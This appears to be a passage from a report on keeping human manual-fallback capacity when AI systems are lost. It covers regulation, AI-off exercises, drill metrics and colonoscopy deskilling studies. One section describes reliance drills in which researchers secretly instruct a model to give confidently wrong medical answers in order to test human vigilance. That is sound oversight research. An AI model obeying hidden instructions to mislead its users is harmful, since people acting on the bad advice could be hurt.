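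A drill that starts with an announcement that the system has failed does not test whether staff would notice the failure themselves. The auditors cited a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both as scripted in typical airline training and in less predictable conditions. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. A service that schedules every drill in advance could therefore overestimate how well its staff would handle a real failure.

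### What has changed since the audit

The FAA had already issued a stronger training rule in November 2013, but airlines had until 2019 to comply. Under that rule, pilots train to fly a departure and an arrival by hand, and examiners assess them on it. They also practise slow flight, bounced landings, stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. This clearly improves on counting landings because it specifies the manual tasks and includes an assessment.

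When the auditors asked for standards to judge whether pilots get enough manual practice, the FAA pointed to its 90-day rule. The auditors left their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. The agency amended the rule in 2020 and 2024, but the text in force in July 2026 still did not mention flying by hand.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests a way for regulators to decide how much manual practice to require. A regulator would first state which errors people must be able to catch unaided, and how reliably. It would then require enough manual shifts or landings to keep them at that level until help could arrive, and test them regularly to check whether the number was right.

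### Continuity rules for hospitals and the power grid

Hospitals, grid operators and banks in the US also have to plan for emergencies. Perez checks three sets of rules and guidance and finds that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. They are the security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law; the grid standards CIP-008 and CIP-009, which cover the response to cyber incidents and the recovery of damaged systems; and the business continuity handbook that US bank examiners use. All three deal with emergency operations, incident response or recovery, and they set recovery objectives rather than demanding a return to normal service.

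An organisation could therefore rehearse its emergency plans faithfully and learn little about its dependence on AI. Suppose the invented grid operator practises losing its main control room. The staff drive to a backup site, log in and take control within two hours. If the backup site runs the same language model and forecasting software, the drill has shown only that the staff can work without the main control room.

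A hospital drill can understate or overstate how well staff would cope without AI. Suppose a hospital switches off its electronic records for a morning. Its nurses have to work on paper, which is harder than losing only the AI, because they would then still have the records. But if the staff know the date and print the AI's risk scores and bed plan the evening before, they spend the morning using AI output that is only a few hours old. In a real outage, that output would be out of date by the next day, and they would have to rank the patients themselves.

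To learn about AI from either drill, the organisation would need to list which AI systems stayed on and which AI outputs staff already had when the drill started.

### Stop requirements in AI law

AI law might seem the natural place for a duty to keep a manual fallback, since anyone who stops a system in use leaves its work for somebody else. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

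- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's measures on generative AI services and on human-like AI services
- Korea's two framework acts, one on AI and one on "intelligent informatization"
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

He counts a requirement if it lets a public authority order a halt, makes a company carry one out, or makes a provider build in the ability to halt. Some of the seven had provisions not yet in force.

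Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and Korea's informatization act deal with stopping a running system. The others restrict a service or its use. Under California's act, for instance, a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer include the required disclosure of where its output came from, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

Perez acknowledges that the survey is probably not exhaustive. It also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and one of those laws could include a duty to keep staff competent. His separate check of US hospital, grid and banking rules covers only part of that gap.

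The best-known provision is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it, who work for the organisation using it, intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. No public authority can invoke the stop, according to Perez, and the act does not define a safe state. For an essential service, the state of the AI is only part of what matters, because a scheduling system can halt cleanly and still leave a hospital with no schedule.

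Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that the act does not specify how these people should stay competent while AI does the routine work. Nor does the act specify how anyone should verify that they could manage without the AI. Overseers have no equivalent of the reactor operators' quarterly shifts or annual test. Article 15 comes closest to providing for a fallback. It states that providers "may" make a system robust through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans.

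Two American bills dealt more with the effects of shutting an AI system down. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring developers to be able to move a dependent operation "to a backup system or an earlier version". But an earlier version is still an AI system, and the backup could be one too. As with the invented bank's second supplier, a company could meet such a requirement even if nobody could do the work by hand.

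Companies' own policies mostly concern whether to develop or release a model. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, as Perez describes it, also requires developers to explain how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. A hospital or grid operator could use that figure to estimate how quickly it might lose the AI, but it would still have to find out how quickly its staff could take over.

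CISA's guidance for industrial plants recommends a failsafe to conventional automation or manual control, which is closer to a manual fallback than anything in these laws. But the guidance is not binding, and a manual failsafe works only if someone at the plant can still run the process by hand.

### Perez's proposals for working without AI

Perez assumes that some attempts to stop an AI system will fail. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 reported AI incidents he analysed. That share partly reflects the database, which collects cases that went wrong and may miss those that somebody stopped quietly. He argues that the law should try to prevent failed stops and also prepare for them, and proposes several safeguards that would also help people carry on without AI.

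He would require providers of physical equipment controlled by an AI agent to fit a clearly marked manual control that does not depend on the agent. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. He accepts that this helps only with hazards that someone present can interrupt.

He recounts an accident that shows why installing a control may not be enough. Early one morning in February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Pressing the button required no skill or permission, whereas taking over a hospital's medication checks or a grid's switching plans requires a great deal of skill. The existence of a manual procedure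 for such work is therefore even weaker evidence that people would use it successfully.

Besides the minimum-service duty on hospitals, banks and utilities, Perez wants each sector's supervisor to have its own fallback plan, because the supervisor may have to work without the same AI it tells others to switch off. For example, a regulator that uses a language model to sort incident reports could be overwhelmed on the day it orders the model withdrawn.

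For certain actions, the law could also require a delay between an AI agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file would stay recoverable for a while. Perez would limit the delay to actions harmful enough to justify the wait, with exceptions where delay is itself dangerous. He would also have institutions keep offline copies of essential records, beyond the agent's reach, and test that they can restore them. Individuals would have a right to usable copies of their critical medical and financial records.

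The offline copies are as important to a manual fallback as they are to stopping an agent. Nurses cannot check a patient's medication by hand if the only current list is in a system that has failed or that they no longer trust. A fallback also needs people who can do the work, but Perez does not say how many should be able to deliver the minimum service or how often they should practise. The reactor rules offer a model for filling this gap, because they require each named person to practise and take a test.

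### Four figures from a drill

A service that runs manual-fallback drills could report four figures for the functions it considers critical:

- **Share drilled live.** The proportion of critical functions that staff have actually carried out by hand in a drill. A discussion of what they would do does not count.
- **Time to manual control.** The time from the failure until people are doing the work by hand, even if they have not yet reached the minimum service level. Restoration time runs on until they reach it.
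- **Output sustained.** Residual human capacity as measured in the drill, reported together with the length of the drill.
- **Age of the last full drill.** The time since staff last ran the function by hand from the failure through to recovery.

The table gives results for an invented hospital with five critical functions that rely on AI. Each live drill lasted four hours, and staff had no access to the AI or its earlier output.

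| Function | Last full drill | Time to manual control | Output sustained ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Live, 3 months ago | 20 minutes (limit 30) | 1.10 |
| Medication checks | Live, 8 months ago | 45 minutes (limit 60) | 0.90 |
| Reading urgent scans | Live, 26 months ago | 40 minutes (limit 60) | 1.20 |
| Operating theatre schedule | Discussion only, 5 months ago | Not measured | Not measured |
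| Laboratory alerts | Never | Not measured | Not measured |

The hospital could report that it has rehearsed four of its five functions, or 80%. Only three of those rehearsals were live, so counting only live drills gives 60%. If a drill must also have taken place within the past twelve months, the share falls to 40%. If staff must also have reached the minimum service level, only triage qualifies, and the share is 20%. A national authority that collected a single percentage from each hospital would have to specify which of these it wanted.

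Triage is less secure than its score suggests. If the nurses slowed by a tenth as they tired, the ratio would fall from 1.10 to 0.99, and a four-hour drill cannot show whether that would happen over a weekend. The 20 minutes they took to gain manual control may also be optimistic, because the drill began with an announcement. If the AI failed silently and the nurses took 50 minutes to notice, they would have manual control after 70 minutes, past the limit of 30.

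Urgent scans have the best score in the table, but that score is also the oldest. Suppose ten doctors took part in that drill, and since then four have left and three have joined. Only six of the current nine have ever done the work in a drill, and none has done so in the past two years. Reactor plants avoid this problem because each operator has to stay in practice. The hospital could similarly record, for each function, the share of current staff who have worked by hand within the past year, which would be zero for urgent scans.

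Managers can also make a drill easier than a real failure. They might choose a quiet Tuesday, bring in extra nurses, or test one function at a time, which lets the same people cover triage in March and medication checks in October. If managers kept the underlying records, as reactor plants do, an inspector could check the staffing and rework a sample of the cases. The inspector could also choose the date of the drill.

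It is harder to decide how old a drill can be before it stops counting. The reactor and pilot rules set intervals from 90 days to two years, but their text does not derive these from how fast a particular skill fades. The hospital's twelve-month limit is also a convention. It might be too long for reading scans and needlessly short for updating a theatre schedule, and the hospital could find out only by retesting the same staff at different intervals.

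## Designing an exercise with the AI switched off

In an AI-off exercise, an organisation switches off its AI systems for a planned period and measures what work staff can still do. Everything else stays on, so a hospital keeps its electronic records and a chemical plant keeps its instruments and alarms. Unlike many established manual drills, this isolates the effect of losing the AI. If the exercise lasts long enough, it also shows how fast unfinished work piles up.

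### The procedure

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. A language model reads each claim and drafts a decision, and 20 caseworkers check the drafts. About 400 of the claims come from households with no other income, and the office must decide those on the day they arrive. Its minimum service level is therefore 400 claims a day.

The managers first choose a function and a loss scenario. They choose claim decisions and assume that every language model is unavailable, so the office cannot switch to another supplier.

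As a baseline, they then record how many claims arrive over two ordinary weeks, how many the office decides, how long claimants wait and how much overtime staff work. Senior caseworkers recheck a random sample of decisions. Without that sample, the office would not know whether errors found during the exercise came from working by hand or had been there all along.

Closing the chatbot leaves other AI running. The office's case-management software includes a machine-learning feature that ranks the queue, and the caseworkers' web searches return AI summaries. No Sloptober (2026), a personal challenge to give up language-model tools for October, lists search summaries and code review among the tools to avoid. No AI Fridays, a weekly practice imposed by the chief executive of the software company HTMX on his firm, bans coding assistants but allows automated reviewers such as Greptile, which relies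 on AI. Either rule could suit an exercise, but the results would mean different things. If a vendor offers no way to turn off an AI feature, the managers should list it as still running.

They should also time the removal. The Compare the Cloud article *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* reports on a 2026 poll of 681 European professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit and security. Of those polled, 59% did not know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

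While the AI is off, the managers track four things:

- **Output.** They count decisions that meet the quality floor, separately for urgent and routine claims.
- **Errors.** Checkers review a random sample without knowing which decisions staff made by hand. To arrange this, the managers mix in some from the baseline weeks.
- **Delay.** They record the age of the oldest undecided claim as well as the average wait, because a few forgotten claims barely move an average.
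- **Strain.** They log overtime, missed breaks and sick leave, and ask staff each day how stressed they are.

It also helps to record who solved the hard cases. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends rehearsing periods when an AI tool is unavailable or gives degraded output, and points out that a team can look well coordinated while the same specialist handles every difficult case. If the benefits office passed only because one veteran answered everyone's questions, it could fail when she is on holiday.

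Before the exercise starts, the managers agree to end it early and restore the AI if any urgent claim goes undecided overnight, or if checkers find more than three wrongful refusals in a day's sample. One named manager can end the exercise without asking anybody. An early end is still a result, so the office should record the day and the reason instead of discarding the exercise.

After the exercise, the office restores the AI and keeps measuring until the backlog is cleared. It fixes what went wrong and repeats the same scenario some months later. If it also changed the scenario, it could not tell whether a better result came from the repairs or from an easier test.

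### How long to run it

Without the language model, each caseworker can decide 25 claims a day at the quality floor, so the office's 20 caseworkers can decide 500. The required minimum is 400, so the residual human capacity is 500/400, or 1.25, and the office passes on daily output. But 1,000 claims still arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 500 a day.

At first this hurts only routine claimants. The caseworkers decide the 400 urgent claims first and spend the rest of the day on 100 of the others. But some claims become urgent while they wait, because a family's savings run out or a landlord starts an eviction. If 2% of the waiting claims become urgent each day, the urgent work grows along with the backlog. The last column assumes the office can decide 1,100 claims a day once the AI is back, so it can clear only 100 old claims a day on top of the new ones.

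| Working day without AI | Backlog at close | Urgent claims due that day | Urgent claims left undecided | Working days to clear the backlog with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 440 | 0 | 25 |
| 11 | 5,500 | 500 | 0 | 55 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 510 | 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 927 | 427 | 100 |

In a one-week exercise, the caseworkers would decide every urgent claim, and the managers could report a pass. If the exercise ran longer, they would fail on the twelfth day, even with the caseworkers working at the same pace. By the twentieth day, nearly half of the urgent claims due would go undecided.

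The office should therefore report that it passes for 11 working days. A week with the AI off, instead of 12 days, is enough to get a good estimate of how fast staff decide claims and how fast waiting claims become urgent, and managers can project the backlog from those rates. The projection leaves out fatigue, which would make the office fail sooner, and any improvement as staff get back into practice, which would delay the failure.

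How far ahead the office should project its backlog depends on the loss it is preparing for. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that hospitals should be ready to have life-saving technology offline for four weeks or longer after a cyberattack or outage. That advice covers computer systems in general, but an AI supplier could plausibly be unavailable for as long. A reversal has no end date, so if the backlog grows steadily, the office will eventually fail unless it hires more people or takes in less work.

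### Discussion, simulation, shadow and live exercises

Few organisations would start by switching off a live system, and there are cheaper versions that answer some of the same questions.

| Version | What staff do | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion only | Talk through the loss of the AI | Whether a plan exists, who takes decisions, and whether two plans count on the same people | Whether anyone can do the work |
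| Simulated | Work without AI on copied or invented cases | Speed and errors, including in emergencies too rare or dangerous to wait for | How staff cope with real queues and interruptions |
| Shadow | Work real cases by hand while the AI-assisted service continues | Speed and errors on current cases, set against the AI-assisted result for the same case | Whether the whole service could keep up |
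| Live | Run the real service without AI | Output, errors and delay under full load, for as long as the exercise lasts | How staff would cope with a longer loss or one that nobody announced |

A discussion, like a written continuity plan, cannot show whether staff can do the work it describes. For example, it cannot establish whether banks' present staff could run the manual reviews in their plans at scale, a question raised in an opinion article in American Banker.

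Hospitals already run something like a shadow exercise for computer downtime. Becker's Hospital Review describes a clinician who practises paper documentation while a supervising colleague keeps the electronic record, and the two may then swap. In the benefits office, two caseworkers could decide 50 of the day's claims by hand while the rest of the office processed the same claims in the usual way. Claimants would receive the usual decision, so a mistake made by hand would harm nobody. But managers would have to multiply the pair's output by ten to estimate the whole office's, which assumes that the other 18 caseworkers are just as good.

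In a live exercise, some claimants would wait longer for their money so that the office could learn something, and they would have reason to object. A live exercise is easiest to justify where managers can restore the AI within minutes and correct mistakes afterwards. Where a mistake could kill someone, a simulation or shadow exercise is usually better, even though it gives weaker evidence. The office could also limit the harm by switching off the AI for only four of its caseworkers, but those four could still get help from colleagues who have it, which would be impossible if everyone lost the AI.

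### What organisations have tried

No government, hospital or company appears to have published measured results from a live AI-off exercise in 2025 or 2026, though some may have run one privately. The public attempts are discussions, personal experiments and proposals.

The exercise closest in name is *AI Interrupted*, an online tabletop exercise (a guided discussion of an imagined crisis) for organisations from several sectors. Its scenario covered misuse of AI as well as its loss. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026), an event notice from a law firm that helped lead the exercise, lists a three-hour session on 2 April 2026. The host was the Business Resilience Council of the Global Resilience Federation, which listed the exercise again for 24 June. Global Resilience Federation's *AI Interrupted* (2026) describes a panel-led discussion intended to identify dependence on AI and test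 "Minimum Viable Service Levels". Such a session can reveal that a firm has never set a minimum, but not whether its staff would reach it. The organisers do not appear to have published any findings.

Governments have rehearsed responses to harm done with AI, which is a different problem from losing it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played Cabinet members facing an AI-enabled threat. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes a hospital exercise based on a scenario in which the IT department cuts every connection to the internet, so the hospital loses far more than AI.

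A proposal for petrochemical plants is much closer to an AI-off exercise. It would have plants prove that people can run a unit safely for 24 to 72 hours without AI. Each plant would define in advance what triggers a switch to manual running, such as corrupted sensor data, and authorize console operators to make the switch themselves. It would also set and test a target time for regaining stable manual control, for example 30 minutes. Afterwards, the AI would at first only make recommendations, which operators would compare with their own choices while still running the unit by hand.

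The plant's automatic shutdown systems work independently of the AI and would stay armed, which makes a live test less dangerous than it would be in many hospitals. Seventy-two hours covers six 12-hour shifts, so the test would include handovers and night work. The proposal uses an imagined distillation column as its example, with one junior operator who has never run it without the AI optimiser. It contains no results from a real plant, so the 30-minute target and the 72-hour limit are still guesses.

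In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, asked 11 heavy users of language models to give them up for four consecutive days of real work. They dropped one participant who broke the rules. The other ten, six of them students, wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted to use a model, and gave interviews afterwards.

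Participants took longer to find information, and one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule. They also accepted lower standards. A graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and others abandoned tasks or put them off until the study ended. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

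Oh and colleagues did not measure output or errors, so nobody can calculate residual human capacity from their study. The 200 diary entries don't show how often people missed the AI either, because the researchers required at least five a day from each person, a minimum total of 200. The diary would still be useful in an AI-off exercise. Participants recorded what prompt they had wanted to enter and how they solved the task instead. In the benefits office, such entries might reveal uses of AI that no register lists, such as translating a claimant's letter.

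Companies have so far used time without AI mainly to maintain workers' skills. *AI Play/Pause Days*, a guide from the workplace software company Atlassian, describes an exercise in which a team of 3 to 15 people works one day with AI and one day without, then compares impressions. According to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?*, David Martin of Boston Consulting Group suggests that workers spend a week without AI every quarter to prove they can still do the job. A week would be long enough to measure something if the employer counted the work done and had someone check it.

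### How an exercise can mislead

The people who run an exercise often want to pass it, and those who take part may dislike working without AI. Both motives can make unaided performance look better than it is.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in a study of software developers. In its first study in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 experienced developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

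This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had returned from the first study, and 4% less among the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR also doubts them because developers avoided working without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

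METR's second study did produce data, so The Next Web overstates the problem when it describes METR as unable to replicate its experiment. But the data leave out the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate. In a measure of how well people work without AI, the same bias makes them look more capable than they are.

Leaving out a single task can change the result considerably. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 5 hours each with AI and 6 hours without it. The tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, figures that one of METR's developers gave for the kind of task he avoided submitting. If the developer in the example leaves out the tenth task, he needs 45 hours with AI and 54 without, so he appears to work at 83% of his usual speed without AI. With all ten tasks, the totals are 47 and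 74 hours, and he works at 64% of his usual speed.

An employer can require staff to take part, which METR could not, but managers can still choose the best people. The remedy is to use whoever is on the ordinary rota that day and to report how many staff the managers excused. The KAIST researchers had good reason to drop the participant who broke the rules, because they wanted to study life without the models. An office that did the same would be removing evidence, because an employee who cannot get through four days without AI would still be on the staff in a real loss of AI.

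Staff can also defer the hard work. If caseworkers set aside 100 complicated claims a day and decide 500 simple ones, their output looks normal until the AI returns and someone has to decide the postponed claims. The office can prevent this by handing out urgent claims first and the rest by date of arrival. It should log every postponed claim and keep counting them for several weeks after the exercise. Falling standards also defer work, though less visibly, because poor decisions come back later as appeals. The office can catch poor decisions only by checking finished work.

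Advance notice distorts an AI-off exercise much as it does a manual drill, because caseworkers who know the date can clear the queue or save AI drafts beforehand. Managers could block access to earlier AI output and announce only a two-month window, leaving an outside inspector to pick the day. In services where complete surprise might be unsafe, the inspector could tell one duty manager in confidence.

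Covert AI use is the hardest distortion to rule out. In the KAIST study, participants who struggled to abstain installed browser extensions that blocked the models, but an extension on a laptop doesn't block them on a phone. According to Compare the Cloud, a third of organisations in the ISACA poll do not require employees to disclose AI use, so many managers would not know what to look for. The benefits office can block AI services on its network and check the traffic logs. It can also promise not to punish anyone and ask staff afterwards, in an anonymous survey, whether they used AI and for what. If five of the 20 admit it, the output figure is too high, but the managers have learned which tasks people felt unable to do alone.

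### What a few passes prove

Even an honest exercise happens only a few times. Suppose the benefits office would fail one AI-off exercise in ten because of illness or an unusually heavy week. Its chance of passing 30 in a row would still be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 straight passes do not establish that the failure rate is much below 10%.

After *n* passes and no failures, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record at 95% confidence is

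p = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3 ÷ *n* once there are more than a handful of passes.

| Passes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An office that ran one exercise a quarter would need seven and a half years to collect 30. By then its staff and AI would have changed, so the early passes would be weak evidence of its current state. The formula also works only if the exercises resemble real losses and do not influence one another. If every exercise takes place in a quiet month, even a hundred passes would not show how the office would do in a busy month such as January.

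A ministry with several hundred similar offices could test 30 of them, chosen at random, in one year. If all 30 passed, up to about 10% of the ministry's offices might still fail. The ministry would not know which ones, but it would have a useful figure for the whole system.

A single office can learn more from an exercise if it records how close it came to failing as well as whether it passed. Five days at about 500 claims against a minimum of 400 are more reassuring than five days at 405, though both count as one pass. If checkers find no serious mistakes in 30 decisions, the error rate is probably below 10%. They would need about 150 decisions without a serious mistake to show that it is probably below 2%. An office can check that many in a few days, but they all come from one team in one week, so they are weak evidence of how another team would do.

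### Tests that leave the AI on

An AI-off exercise does not show whether staff would notice that a running AI system had gone wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate test, the reliance drill, in which an investigator secretly makes the AI give bad advice and watches whether the user rejects it. Companies test their employees in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

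The investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. Hunter and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini such an instruction and asked it which heart disorder goes with a particular heart sound. The model confidently named the wrong disorder, although it usually answers correctly without the instruction. A medical student who accepted the answer would fail the drill.

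Planting errors in real work is risky, so the investigator must be able to step in before anyone acts on the bad advice. Unannounced drills give a more realistic picture of behaviour, but where the danger is too great, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would confine them to a training environment. They also warn that staff who resent being tricked may become too suspicious of good advice or turn to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They suggest debriefing staff after each drill to reduce both problems.

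Doing well on a test of catching the AI's mistakes does not guarantee doing well on a test of working without it, or the reverse. A caseworker who spots every bad draft may still decide only 25 claims a day by hand, since recognising a mistake is usually quicker than working out the whole decision. Another may decide claims accurately without the AI, yet approve any draft it produces late in the afternoon.

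Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. A caseworker who has forgotten the benefit rules would probably accept a bad draft and fail the drill, but would not be over-reliant in this sense, because they could not have done better alone. The managers could distinguish this caseworker from an over-reliant one by giving both similar claims with the AI off. The over-reliant caseworker needs to check drafts more carefully, and the other needs to relearn the rules.

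## Auditing what staff can do unaided

An AI-off exercise measures a whole team, so one strong colleague can hide several weak ones. A skill audit tests each person on the tasks they would have to do without AI and shows managers who can do which part of the work. Researchers have come close to such an audit in colonoscopy, because hospitals already count what doctors find. They disagree about whether using AI has made doctors worse at working without it.

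### How an audit works

Suppose the benefits office audits its 20 caseworkers two years after its first AI-off exercise. Twelve of them decided claims by hand before the office adopted the language model, and the other eight have only ever checked the model's drafts.

The managers first list the tasks that the manual fallback needs, which differ from those caseworkers do now. Without the AI, someone has to sort urgent claims from routine ones, spot forged payslips, work out what each household is owed and issue the payment. Managers would miss most of these tasks if they drew up the list by watching an ordinary day's work.

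An office of 20 can test everyone. A ministry with several hundred offices would have to draw names at random from the rota.

The test cases must be new to the staff, and independent experts must have determined the correct answers. Some errors are too rare to supply enough test cases, so *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends seeding, which means planting known errors among verified cases. A seeded test measures only the kinds of error its designers thought to plant. Managers therefore start with the errors that would do the most harm and include unfamiliar cases, since an AI may fail because the work has changed.

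Auditors set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. For staff who decide claims, it might be 90% of decisions correct at a pace of 25 a day. If the auditors waited for the results, they would be tempted to choose a mark that most of the staff had reached.

The score has to count false alarms as well as misses, because a caseworker who rejected every payslip would catch every forgery. A standard measure does this:

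**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The hit rate is the share of forged payslips that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine payslips that they flag. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Someone who guesses scores 0.

Suppose one caseworker flags 90 of 100 forged payslips but also 40 of 100 genuine ones. Her d′ is about 1.5. A colleague flags 75 of the forgeries and 5 of the genuine payslips, so his d′ is about 2.3. He is better at telling forged payslips from genuine ones, although she catches more forgeries. If she flagged genuine payslips as rarely as he does, she would catch only about 46 of the forgeries.

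A test of this size gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The test can therefore distinguish these two people, but it is too imprecise to show a small decline in either of them a year later.

Repeated tests can show how fast a skill fades. In the paper's model, independent sources of evidence add up as d′ squared, so the office can subtract an untrained person's squared d′ from the team's. Suppose untrained recruits have a d′ of 0.5 and the team has 2.0. The team's skill is 4.00 − 0.25, or 3.75. If its d′ falls to 1.8 after a year without practice, its skill is 3.24 − 0.25, or 2.99, and it has kept about 80% of what it had. The office would need several rounds of testing, or results from other offices, before it could trust that figure. It would also need records of any practice between tests, because new learning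 can hide forgetting.

### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

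*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were running a trial in which they used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

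The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra procedures replaced screening, so the total workload may have grown by less than this increase. But they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether anyone hurried.

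The patients after the AI arrived were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as would happen if those centres had just had an unusually good three months beforehand.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. This makes the decline harder to interpret. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, but a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas would also have lowered detection on days with and without the AI.

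In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading. They suggest that doctors may shift attention from spotting growths to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next, which they call skill reallocation. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Reallocation may well be worthwhile as long as the AI works, but it is still a loss for a manual fallback, because patients would then get the unaided detection rate. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as designed to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

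*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, has since found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
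|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers allowed for which doctors did the work, the less experienced doctors had almost the same detection rate in the last phase as in the first. Their unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase mostly because some doctors with low detection rates did very few procedures then. The group also gained more than a year of experience between the two phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

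The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection runs from a 24% drop to a 12% rise among the experienced Norwegian doctors, and from a 47% drop to an 11% drop among the Polish doctors. A drop of between 11% and 24% would fit both results, although the two teams counted different growths and used different AI systems.

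Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a reversal but less so for an outage, when people need their unaided skill immediately. The trial aimed for at least 100 procedures from each doctor in the last phase, and an average over that many could hide a bad first week.

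A Japanese study fits the timing explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years while half its examination rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers did not assign patients at random, and over three years doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI.

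*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the findings inconsistent, which seems fair. A hospital cannot tell from these studies whether its own doctors have lost skill, so it would have to test them.

A formal test might still miss the kind of decline that the Polish data suggest. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. People usually try hard on a test, so the same doctors might pass one and still find fewer adenomas in their routine work. An audit therefore also needs to check some routine unaided work.

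### What to test separately

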